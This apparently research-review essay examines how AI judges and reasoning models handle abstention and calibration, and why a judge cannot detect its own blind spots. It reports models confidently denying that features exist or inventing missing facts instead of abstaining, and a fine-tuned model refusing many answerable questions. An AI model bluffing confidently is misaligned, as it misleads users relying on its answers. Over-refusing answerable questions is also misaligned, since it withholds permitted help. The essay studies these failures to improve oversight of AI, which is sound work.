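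When the researchers gave the right-or-wrong model the same instructions to analyse its doubts, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term did not rank answers best in every test. On HotpotQA its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the average probability that the right-or-wrong model assigned to its answer's tokens. In a second experiment on mathematics, a separate model trained to predict which answers were right reached 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the Brier-trained model. On unfamiliar topics, though, the separate model's AUROC was 0.55, while the Brier-trained model's was 0.60.

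### Training for reasoning and abstention

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and developers often train them with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics and code. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained less often on unanswerable questions than the ordinary chat models from which developers had made them. Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, draws on 20 datasets and contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg/kg when the dog's weight is missing. They compared two pairs of models: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions' abstention rate on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average. It was lower even on mathematics and science, where they answered more of the answerable questions correctly.

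Both reasoning models had learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't directly test right-or-wrong rewards. The Tülu 3 series allows a direct test because it includes a public copy of the model from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and then from human preferences, but it fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that could be verified as correct. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

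These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their abstentions were identified by a small language model that was 88% accurate. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides more recent evidence. It tests 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, 300 of which concern features that the game's wiki described only after March 2025. The models could use their own knowledge and, in some tests, wiki passages from before that date. Thirteen of the models let the user switch reasoning on and off, which allows a cleaner comparison because the model's weights stay the same. Without the wiki passages, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of these 13 models and increased it in none.

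Most of the lost abstentions became denials that the feature exists. For example, when asked how many armour points copper horse armour gives (the answer is 4), Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on replied that the game has no such item, so it gives 0. The finding about reasoning would change if denials counted as abstentions. For a judge of arguments, the stricter scoring, which doesn't count them, seems right, because a judge that calls an unfamiliar lemma false has given a verdict that may be wrong.

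When the models had wiki passages, reasoning raised correct abstention from 35% to 63% in Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 36% to 16% in Qwen3.5 27B. Retrieving five passages raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17% to 56%, but letting models ask for more passages lowered it to 46% and raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than a percentage point. A judge that searches before abstaining may therefore find related material that makes it confident without settling the question.

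A model can notice that a question is flawed and still fail to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory conditions. The prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The rate at which they did so ranged from 17% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) to 54% (Qwen3-14B). In the other cases they made up the missing facts or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

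Liu and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' internal activity to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When the researchers interrupted models stuck in endless reasoning and asked for an answer, the models could correctly answer "I don't know" in more than half of these cases. Monitoring the internal signal and steering the models towards abstaining raised abstention rates to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. The probes might have learned to recognise how the researchers had altered the problems, but the answers after interruption suggest that the models had often noticed the flaw. The study didn't include any ordinary chat models, so it doesn't show that training for reasoning caused the failures.

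In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the problem with further training. They first compared reasoning and chat versions of six models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and confirmed that the reasoning versions were relatively worse at abstaining. The reasoning versions usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but then kept going. By contrast, the 83 people in a separate experiment spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

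The new reward penalises reasoning that continues after this point:

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that another language model determines to have identified missing information. Accuracy is 1 if the model answers an answerable question correctly or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. A model that identifies the missing information in sentence 5 and abstains after sentence 20 gets 0.63. If it abstains after sentence 6, it gets 0.92.

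Tsvilodub and colleagues used this reward to train three models with about 4 billion parameters (versions of Qwen3, Phi-4-mini and Nemotron 3) and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. All four abstained more often on unanswerable questions. The average gain was 14.7% according to the abstract, while the results section reports that the share of these questions on which the models abstained rose by 0.175. Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. A simple length penalty shortened the reasoning much more but lowered accuracy by 0.09.

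Abstention probably improved mainly because 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and the reward gave credit for saying so. The shorter reasoning does not explain the whole improvement, since rewarding accuracy alone also improved abstention but shortened the reasoning on unanswerable questions by only 7%.

This reward also teaches only one kind of abstention, abstaining on questions that have no answer. Leaving length aside, the model that is 60% sure of its answer should always answer, because there is at most a 40% chance that the question is unanswerable. It would get nothing for abstaining on a question that has an answer but is too hard for it. A judge is in that situation when it has a complete argument but lacks the competence to assess it, as Opus 4 did with Critique 1.

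### Abstaining more without knowing more

Training can raise a model's rate of correct abstention by making it abstain more often on all questions, including answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, while all 27 models in the main comparison attempted at least 78%.

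Thakur and colleagues plotted the two rates against each other. All three fine-tuned models lay on or near the best trade-off that other models had achieved, and none lay clearly beyond it. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off had nearly the same rate of correct abstention as Trust-Align 3B, 87.7%, while attempting 78.7% of the answerable questions. Fine-tuning seems to have raised the models' threshold for answering without making them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A user could have achieved much the same by raising the threshold on a confidence score, and could have lowered it again later. The fine-tuned models are small, so the result doesn't rule out that training could work better on larger ones. Size alone doesn't seem to help, though. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with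 correct abstention.

A test can also measure guessing directly, by dividing the number of questions a model got wrong by the number it either got wrong or declined to answer. This guessing rate differs from an error rate because it leaves out the questions the model got right. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a guessing rate of 60%, it gives 24 wrong answers, and its selective error (the share of its answers that are wrong) is 29%. If the second has a guessing rate of 5%, it gives two wrong answers, and its selective error is about 3%.

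But a low guessing rate can also come from needless caution. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions has a guessing rate of 50%. If it also withheld 20 of its right answers, the rate would fall to 33%, although it would still give 20 wrong answers. Anyone comparing models therefore also needs the number of right answers, just as they need coverage to interpret selective error.

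### Ten models that learned to predict their own accuracy

A better reward can only help if the model has some way to tell which of its answers are wrong. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated what models learn when they are trained to predict their own errors. The study used ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi, with multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning first, so an error usually meant that they lacked the knowledge.

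For each question, Yax and colleagues calculated two numbers from the probabilities a model gave the options. *Accuracy* is the probability of the correct option. *Consistency* measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour. With M options and probabilities p₁ to p_M, it is

1 − H/log M, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M).

H is the entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. Consistency is therefore 0 for an even spread and 1 when all the probability is on one option. Three cases with four options show how it differs from accuracy:

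| Correct option | Other three options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first model knows the answer, and the second is confidently wrong, but their consistency is identical.

The researchers then trained a modified copy of each model, with a linear probe on its last layer, to predict the original model's accuracy on a given question. They trained each copy on one dataset at a time, with five runs per dataset, and tested it on topics absent from the training data. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04. Afterwards, the correlation between the probe's prediction and accuracy was 0.73 on the new topics. The training seems to have worked, though part of the gain may come from using a probe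 instead of a written number.

The models had mostly learned to predict how consistently they would pick the same answer, rather than how often they would be right. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its predicted accuracy on other medical topics had a correlation of 0.81 with its true accuracy but 0.94 with its consistency. It predicted high accuracy on many questions where its true accuracy was close to zero, because it reliably picked the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although its true accuracy was often lower. Most of the ten models showed this pattern on medicine and science.

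On arithmetic, the predictions did track accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, whereas the medical test included whole specialties, such as ophthalmology, that were missing from the training set. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every test.

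Yax and colleagues checked this explanation on 38,581 test questions by measuring how similar each was to its 100 nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely the prediction tracked consistency relative to accuracy. Models learned to track consistency early in training. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training data. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, the models still tracked consistency but lost most of their ability to track accuracy.

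In their interpretation, a model can tell how settled its own answer to any question is, but it can't tell in the same way whether the answer is true. A false belief learned from unreliable text may be as firm as a true one. On questions similar to its training data, the model can instead learn from its record which ones it tends to get wrong, much as a teacher learns this about a student. That knowledge doesn't extend to subjects for which the model has no record. Kadavath and colleagues' results fit this account, since their models predicted well on new trivia questions but only slightly better than chance on school mathematics.

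Consistency is still a useful guide where a model is usually right, because most of its consistent answers are then correct. But consistency doesn't distinguish these from the consistent answers that are wrong. If a model is equally consistent on 100 unfamiliar questions and gets 90 right, training can teach it to report 0.9 confidence in every answer. Like Judge A, it would then be perfectly calibrated but could withhold the ten wrong answers only by withholding all 100.

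Rewards can achieve less when a model can observe only its own consistency. Damani and colleagues' formula gives a model the highest reward for reporting its true chance of being right, but such a model has to estimate that chance from its consistency. Depending on the threshold, a larger penalty for errors would make the model more cautious about all its settled answers or only about its unsettled ones, but it wouldn't separate true answers from false ones in either case.

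The models in this experiment were small and had to choose from a list without reasoning first. A larger model that reasons before answering might detect contradictions that it couldn't detect when answering directly, so the boundary could lie further from the training data.

### From answering questions to judging reasoning

None of these experiments trained a model to judge arguments. The reward calculation still applies to such a judge, because it depends only on the probability of being right and the value of each outcome. The experimental results are less certain to apply. Most unanswerable questions in these studies lack a fact or contain a contradiction, so a model can learn to look for that defect, whereas an argument that is too difficult for the judge may have no defect.

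The closest result for judges comes from Radharapu and colleagues, whose linear probe improved calibration on JudgeBench but hardly changed how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. One would expect this if the probe had learned how often the judge was wrong but not which verdicts were wrong. However, the researchers didn't test whether the probe was tracking consistency.

Labels are also much harder to obtain. Damani and colleagues could check their 20,000 training answers automatically against references. Experts would need about 1,700 to 5,000 hours to rate 20,000 critiques, at 5 to 15 minutes each. A model could be trained on a small set of expert ratings, but if Yax and colleagues are right, its confidence would track correctness only on arguments similar to those in the set.

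Having another automated judge supply the labels would be cheaper, but it weakens the penalty for guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, so that a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. If the judge marks one in five wrong answers as correct, a model that is 70% sure has a 76% chance of getting credit, so it should now answer. Kalai and colleagues note that several standard benchmarks already use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct.

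The Aunt Dahlia case would be hard for any of these methods. A penalty of 9 for wrong verdicts would have given Opus 4 a strong reason to abstain if it had registered any doubt about Critique 1, but its answer showed none. To lower its confidence on that critique in particular, training would probably have needed examples where the model mistook a report of someone's moral belief for a moral claim, labeled by someone who had noticed the mistake.

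## Why a judge cannot see its own blind spots

Thresholds and training both rely on some signal of doubt from the judge, and there may be none on the items it gets wrong. One possible reason is that the judge can't distinguish these items from those it gets right. Another is that detecting an error often takes the same ability as avoiding it. In both cases, the information needed to fix a blind spot has to come from outside the judge.

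### Arguments that look the same to a judge

Consider two short arguments:

1. Aunt Dahlia knows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The argument "Aunt Dahlia knows that P, therefore P" is valid, because nobody can know something false. If "knows" is changed to "believes", the argument becomes invalid, because people can believe false things. A judge that registers only that Aunt Dahlia holds this view, and not whether she knows it or merely believes it, will give both arguments the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. It will also give both the same confidence and the same reasons. If asked after each argument whether it might have missed something, it will give the same answer both times.

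Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that this holds for any judge that satisfies a few assumptions. Let P(s) be the judge's percept of an input s, meaning everything about s that can affect the judge's output. Inputs with the same percept form a cell, and the cells together divide up all possible inputs, which is why Mahran calls this a partition theory. Anything the judge computes from its percept can be written as f(s) = g(P(s)) for some function g. If two arguments s₁ and s₂ are in the same cell, then P(s₁) = P(s₂), and so

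f(s₁) = g(P(s₁)) = g(P(s₂)) = f(s₂).

The proof holds whether the function f is the verdict, the confidence, or the judge's report on its own weaknesses. When the judge sees the two arguments separately, its percepts are the same as if it had seen one argument twice.

The proof allows the judge to have low confidence in both verdicts. It could even be perfectly calibrated over a whole cell, as Judge A is. But it can't give its right verdicts in that cell more confidence than its wrong ones, so a threshold will accept all of them or none.

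Mahran assumes that the judge carries no memory from one item to the next. For models that choose their words partly at random, the random seed counts as part of the input. Different seeds can then produce different verdicts on arguments 1 and 2, but any given verdict is as likely for argument 1 as for argument 2. Agreement across ten runs will therefore distinguish the two arguments only by luck.

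The result also covers only arguments given to the judge in separate prompts. A prompt that contains both arguments is a third input, and a judge might well detect the difference between "knows" and "believes" when they appear side by side. Finally, the cells have exact boundaries, whereas a real model may respond weakly to a difference. Mahran leaves open how far the results extend to such cases.

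A more serious limitation for language models is that Mahran counts every route from input to output as perception, including copying. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word can distinguish all inputs, so strictly speaking no two different arguments fall in the same cell. Opus 4 described Premise 1 correctly, so in Mahran's terms its mistake was a failure of competence rather than perception.

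The same proof does apply to part of a model's computation. If the difference between two arguments never reaches the step that produces the verdict and the confidence, neither output can depend on that difference, even if the model could quote both arguments perfectly. Whether this happens in a particular model has to be tested.

Mahran also works out when a second judge helps. Suppose there are 20 worked solutions, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning for each final answer from 0 to 9. A judge that uses only the final answer sorts them into ten cells, each containing a valid and a flawed solution. A longer rubric about the final answer can't split these cells. A second judge that uses only the validity of the reasoning sorts the solutions into two cells, but the two judges together can tell all 20 apart.

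Adding a judge lets a group tell more arguments apart exactly when the new judge can distinguish a pair that no existing member can. Running the same judge again doesn't do this, and neither does adding a different model that fails to distinguish the same arguments, though averaging their verdicts may still reduce random error. If a judge confuses knowing with believing, a program that searches for the word "believes" would add more to what the group can distinguish than nine extra runs would, but someone would still have to know that the word matters.

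### Solving a problem in order to grade it

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a model that fits failures of competence better. The researchers studied systems that improve an AI agent by repeatedly rewriting its instructions and keeping each new version only if it scores higher. These systems normally check the agent's answers against known correct ones, and the researchers wanted to know when a judge without the correct answers could check them instead.

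They assume that such a judge works out its own answer and accepts the candidate answer if the two match. Suppose a question has k possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability c, its competence. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other k − 1 answers, and its errors are independent of the candidate's.

The judge then accepts a right answer with probability c. It accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is wrong in the same way, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the AUROC is ½ × (1 + the share of right answers it accepts − the share of wrong answers it accepts). (This AUROC measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, not how well its confidence separates its own right and wrong verdicts.) Substituting gives

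½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)] = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1)).

With four possible answers and a competence of 0.4, the judge accepts 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.60. At a competence of 0.25, the same as guessing, the AUROC is 0.50. If the answer is free text, two independent errors almost never match, so a competence of 0.4 gives an AUROC of 0.70.

Errors often aren't independent, because models trained on similar text tend to fall for the same wrong answers. Let ρ be the probability that the judge arrives at the same wrong answer as the candidate when the candidate is wrong. The AUROC becomes

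½ × (1 + c − ρ).

In the example with four answers, the judge shared 20% of the candidate's errors (ρ = 0.2). If it shares 40% instead, the AUROC falls to 0.50 with no change in the judge's competence. If it shares more than 40%, it will accept wrong answers more often than right ones. Competence above 1/k is therefore not sufficient for an AUROC above 0.50, though it is necessary unless the judge shares fewer errors than independent guessing would produce.

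When a judge works out its own answer and makes the same error as the candidate, their agreement also looks like confirmation. The judge has no more reason to doubt the answer than when both are right.

### Tests of the model

Chen and colleagues recorded how Claude Sonnet scored answers written by Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and also tested Haiku as a judge. The judges' scores did not affect which instructions the system kept. The researchers estimated each judge's competence by having it answer the questions itself. They treat the formula as an upper limit because noise and shared errors both lower the AUROC.

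| Questions | Judge | Solved alone | Upper limit on AUROC | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 27% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual, free text | Sonnet | 57% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual, free text | Haiku | 63% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Sonnet | 63% | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Haiku | 54% | 0.694 | 0.794 |

The mathematics and factual results compare right and wrong answers to the same question, but the science results compare answers across questions because the system answered each science question only once. Comparing across questions can inflate the AUROC, since a judge can raise it by giving higher scores to answers on easy questions.

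This may explain why Haiku exceeded the limit on science questions. Another possible explanation is that reading the candidate's reasoning helped Haiku find the right answer. Its competence would have to rise from 0.54 when working alone to about 0.69 while grading for the formula to allow an AUROC of 0.794.

Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet but was worse at grading them. Haiku had also written the answers being graded, so shared errors are a natural explanation. By the formula, Haiku's AUROC would correspond to sharing about 37% of the candidate's errors, compared with 10% for Sonnet. Noisier scores could also have lowered Haiku's AUROC.

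Four judges from other developers showed a similar pattern. On mathematics they solved between 8% and 21% of the questions, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.31 to 0.57. On the factual questions they solved between 33% and 80%, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. DeepSeek-V4-flash had an AUROC of 0.76 on science, where it solved 73% of the questions, but 0.31 on mathematics, where it solved 8%. (It ran out of tokens before answering 75% of the mathematics questions, so the 8% may understate its ability.)

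These results support the link between solving and grading better than they support the exact formula. For example, Qwen-7B solved 33% of the factual questions, so the formula limits its AUROC to 0.67, but it scored 0.77. None of these AUROCs excludes the effect of easy questions, so it isn't clear how many of the scores above the formula's limit are real violations of it.

Published benchmark scores can also overstate a judge's competence. Sonnet got 84% of the science questions right when the researchers ignored the ones it failed to answer, but 63% when they counted them as wrong. It got 55% on a newer set of similar questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training.

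Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial, with two or three runs per condition, in which judges decided which new instructions to keep. A judge with an AUROC of 0.735 on factual questions accepted no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the good ones. A judge with an AUROC of 0.620 had a false-accept rate of 0.33, the same as random acceptance. On mathematics, a judge with an AUROC of 0.425 had a false-accept rate of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for random acceptance. Even the best of these judges didn't produce a better final agent than random acceptance, so a good AUROC seems to protect against harmful changes without ensuring progress.

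### When checking is easier than solving

The model applies when a question has a single right answer and the judge grades without a rubric or outside evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it underestimates judges when a simple check is enough, such as confirming the units of an answer. Factoring 8,633 takes some work, but anyone who can multiply can verify that it equals 89 × 97. A judge can also reject a bad proof after finding one false step, without being able to prove the theorem.

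A judge can often assess an argument without settling the larger question it raises. For example, a judge can see that Critique 1 fails without deciding whether an "ought" can follow from an "is", by checking whether the first premise claims that Bertie ought to marry Madeline or only that Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to.

But the judge still has to solve the smaller question. That question has only two possible answers, so the formula reduces to an AUROC of c. Only one of them is wrong, so a judge that gets the question wrong will always agree with a critique that is also wrong. Opus 4 made the same mistake as Critique 1 and agreed with it.

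More capable judges can solve more of these smaller questions, and the best current models would do much better than the ones in these experiments. They should make fewer errors, but the remaining errors will be on questions they can't solve, where they are least able to check themselves.

### Unskilled and unaware

Ehrlinger et al. (2008) describe a similar idea about people, using grammar as an example. Someone who doesn't know the rules will write ungrammatical sentences and also have trouble recognising the errors. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, called this a "dual burden". They gave people tests of humour, grammar and logic, then asked them how well they had done. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

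Much of this gap could be a statistical artefact. By definition, people in the bottom quarter are at about the 12th percentile on average. If everyone put themselves at the 62nd percentile regardless of ability, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 26, even though both groups had equal insight into their own ability.

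Regression to the mean produces a milder version of this pattern whenever self-estimates are only loosely related to test scores, because people with an extreme score on one measure tend to be less extreme on the other. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) adds that the limits of the scale matter, since someone at the very bottom cannot underestimate their score. The effect may also vary between skills. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) reports little evidence of it for creative ability.

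Some of the original evidence is harder to explain by statistics alone. In one study, students who were weak at grammar were less accurate at grading other people's grammar. In another, a short course in logic helped people recognise their limitations. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites both studies as evidence against a purely statistical explanation in its summary of the dispute.

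The grammar study is the closest parallel to an automated judge, because the students were grading someone else's work. It also supports the main point even if the least skilled people are not the most overconfident.

The type of error may also matter. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2021) used a reasoning test whose questions each have an intuitive but wrong answer, and found that giving those answers predicted overconfidence. Opus 4's error looks similar, since the word "ought" in a premise easily suggests that the premise makes a moral claim.

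### Checking a judge by its own record

A judge that reviews its past verdicts can miss its blind spots because it may repeat the same mistakes. Suppose it rereads 100 arguments that report someone's moral beliefs, and experts would agree with 65 of its verdicts. If the judge repeats its mistakes on the other 35, it will mark all 100 verdicts as right and conclude that it is perfectly reliable on such arguments.

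Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, discusses the same problem for sense perception. Someone who sees a goldfinch outside the window could check by looking again, asking someone else to look, or examining a photograph, but each of these methods relies on the senses. A long list of such checks might show that 97% of perceptual beliefs are true, but anyone who relies on the list is already trusting perception. Alston calls this argument for the reliability of perception epistemically circular, because people can get its premises only by relying on the source whose reliability they are trying to establish. It isn't circular in the usual sense, since "perception is reliable" isn't one of the premises.

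Alston doesn't think this makes such arguments worthless. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that perception is reliable, then a good track record can justify them in believing that it is. But the record can't persuade someone who really doubts perception, because that person won't accept its entries.

Checking a source against itself also can't distinguish good sources from bad ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later work in which Alston calls this "a stone instead of bread", because one could defend crystal balls in the same way. The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who tests her fuel gauge by looking only at the gauge. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. The gauge ends up with a perfect record,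 as it would have even if it were broken.

A judge that grades its own verdicts is reasoning in a circle, as Roxanne does. But unlike someone who doubts perception, the judge's users have other ways to check its verdicts. Experts can read the arguments, and for some tasks a program can verify the answer. The check becomes circular again if the checker is a copy of the judge or a model that learned from the judge's labels.

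Experts have limits too. Mahran points out that showing that an evaluator is adequate takes a better evaluator, which must then be shown to be adequate too. The experts who gave Critique 3 nearly full marks may all have missed Brown's point that premises can be jointly moral without being individually moral. Even so, outside checks only need experts who notice some of the judge's mistakes.

### Evidence about one's own reliability

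Suppose outside checks show that 35% of a judge's verdicts on reports of moral beliefs are wrong. This error rate is evidence about the judge, not about whether any particular argument is sound. Philosophers call this kind of evidence *higher-order evidence*, and they disagree about how it should affect a person's original belief.

*Higher-Order Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the standard example of a pilot called Aisha. She correctly calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. Pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only 50% of the time.

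According to the *steadfast* view, Aisha should stay confident, because the gauges and maps still support her conclusion. *Level-splitters* think she should stay confident about the fuel but doubt that her evidence supports this confidence. According to *calibrationism*, she should lower her confidence to 50%. Ye (2023) defends a version of this view in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*.

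The main argument for Aisha lowering her confidence is that it would be reckless to set off across the Pacific after learning about the hypoxia. Another problem with level-splitting is that she could treat each of her conclusions as true, build up a perfect record as Roxanne did, and decide that she was never impaired. The main argument against lowering her confidence is that she would be setting aside good evidence. Someone who reasons perfectly will usually end up with less accurate beliefs if they take such warnings into account.

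Lowering an automated judge's confidence seems right whichever philosophical view is correct, because the user has to choose a policy for many verdicts and can't tell which ones the judge reasoned through correctly. If 65% of the verdicts on some type of argument are right, 0.65 is the useful confidence for each of them until the user can tell them apart.

The warning could also fail if Aisha argued that her calculation shows she has enough fuel, that she reached that same conclusion, and that the hypoxia therefore hasn't affected her. Many philosophers who think she should lower her confidence accept an *independence* principle, which rules out this reply because it relies on the calculation in doubt.

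A judge could make the same mistake. If its prompt warns that it often misreads reports of beliefs, it might reread Critique 1, find the "ought" in Premise 1 again, and conclude that the warning doesn't apply. It may be safer to have a separate program lower the judge's confidence on every argument of that type. A warning in the prompt could still help if it made the judge reason differently, as worked examples did for Cooper and colleagues.

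Aisha's hypoxia is no reason for someone on the ground with the same figures to doubt the conclusion. Similarly, one judge's poor record on reports of beliefs is no reason to distrust another judge that doesn't share the weakness. Escalating to the second judge can therefore recover verdicts that the first has to withhold.

Knowing an error rate doesn't reveal which verdicts are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes Anton and Ana, who reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The evidence supports Anton's conclusion. Both then learn that people in their situation are right only 60% of the time. If both lower their confidence to 60%, each still favors their original conclusion. Ana is less overconfident, but the statistic gives her no way to find out that she made the mistake.

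### Lowering confidence on known weaknesses

The best reply to these arguments is that a judge only has to identify the types of question it tends to get wrong, not its individual errors. Another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this is possible. Chloe is looking at an unmarked clock face with the minute hand at about 20 minutes past. She can't see whether it is at 19, 20 or 21, but she can recognize this limit by thinking about her situation, so she spreads her confidence over the nearby minutes.

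A judge could do the same with reports of moral beliefs. This is consistent with Mahran's proof, because every argument in a cell still gets the same confidence. Judge B, for example, got only 65 of its 100 confident verdicts on such arguments right. The table shows its total score on them for three values of the penalty c.

| What B knows | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it answers all 100 | 30 | −40 | −250 |
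| Its error rate on this type | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Which verdicts are wrong | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Knowing the error rate prevents most of the loss when the penalty for errors is high. With a penalty of 9, it saves 250 points, and knowing exactly which verdicts are wrong would save only another 65. If the penalty is low, knowing the error rate makes no difference, because B should answer anyway.

Chen and colleagues show something similar for difficulty. A judge that scored answers only by how easy the question was would still have an AUROC above 0.5, because easy questions get more right answers. But it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. On the factual questions, Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.735 when they compared only answers to the same question, so about a third of its advantage over guessing seems to have come from recognising easy questions.

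Like multicalibration, this approach works only if the judge, or whatever program adjusts its confidence, can recognise the type of question. Arguments that report someone's moral beliefs are easy to recognise, but critiques based on mistaking a report of a belief for a moral claim are much harder, because recognising Critique 1 as one of them requires noticing its mistake. A judge that noticed the mistake could reject the critique instead of lowering its confidence. In general, a judge can learn to be cautious about types of argument it can identify without detecting the error, though it may still need examples similar to the new arguments, as Yax and colleagues' results suggest.

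A broader type of argument may be easier to recognise, but errors can make up too small a share of the verdicts on it to trigger abstention. Suppose B can recognise only that an argument mentions morality. If 400 of its 700 confident verdicts are on such arguments, and these include all 35 errors, B's accuracy on the type is 91%. With a threshold of 0.9, B would still answer all 400.

Partial recognition can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose B recognizes a report of a belief only when it contains the word "believes". Of the 100 reports, 60 contain the word, and B gets 45 of those right. The other 40 use phrases such as "in Aunt Dahlia's view", and B gets only 20 of them right. B lowers its confidence on the 60 to 0.75, which is below its threshold of 0.9, so it withholds its answers on them. It still answers the other 40, along with the 600 ordinary arguments it always gets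 right.

B's selective error falls from 5% to about 3%, but recalibrating B on the 640 verdicts it still gives, of which 620 are right, would raise its confidence in all of them from 0.95 to 0.97. That includes its verdicts on the 40 reports it doesn't recognise, where it is right only half the time.

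## Finding a judge's blind spots from outside

Finding a judge's blind spots requires comparing its verdicts with something that doesn't share them. Researchers have planted faults in sound reasoning, reread reasoning that a deployed judge had accepted, added a second judge, and handed part of the work to a search engine or a proof checker. These methods can all catch errors that the judge expresses no doubt about, but each leaves something unchecked.

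### Planted faults

A researcher can introduce a known flaw into sound reasoning and check whether the judge detects it. The researcher already knows the right verdict, without paying an expert.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, did this with worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some solutions lacked a required step, some contained an invented supporting fact, and some were intact. Four open models judged whether the answer followed. The table gives the share of solutions each model marked invalid.

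| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The 26B judge passed 95.3% of the solutions with a missing step, but it does react to some faults. It flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact and only 2.0% of the intact ones. Without these two figures, the 95.3% could mean that it passes nearly everything, as Qwen2.5-3B did. Madiraju suggests that an invented fact is visible on the page, whereas noticing a missing step requires reconstructing the derivation.

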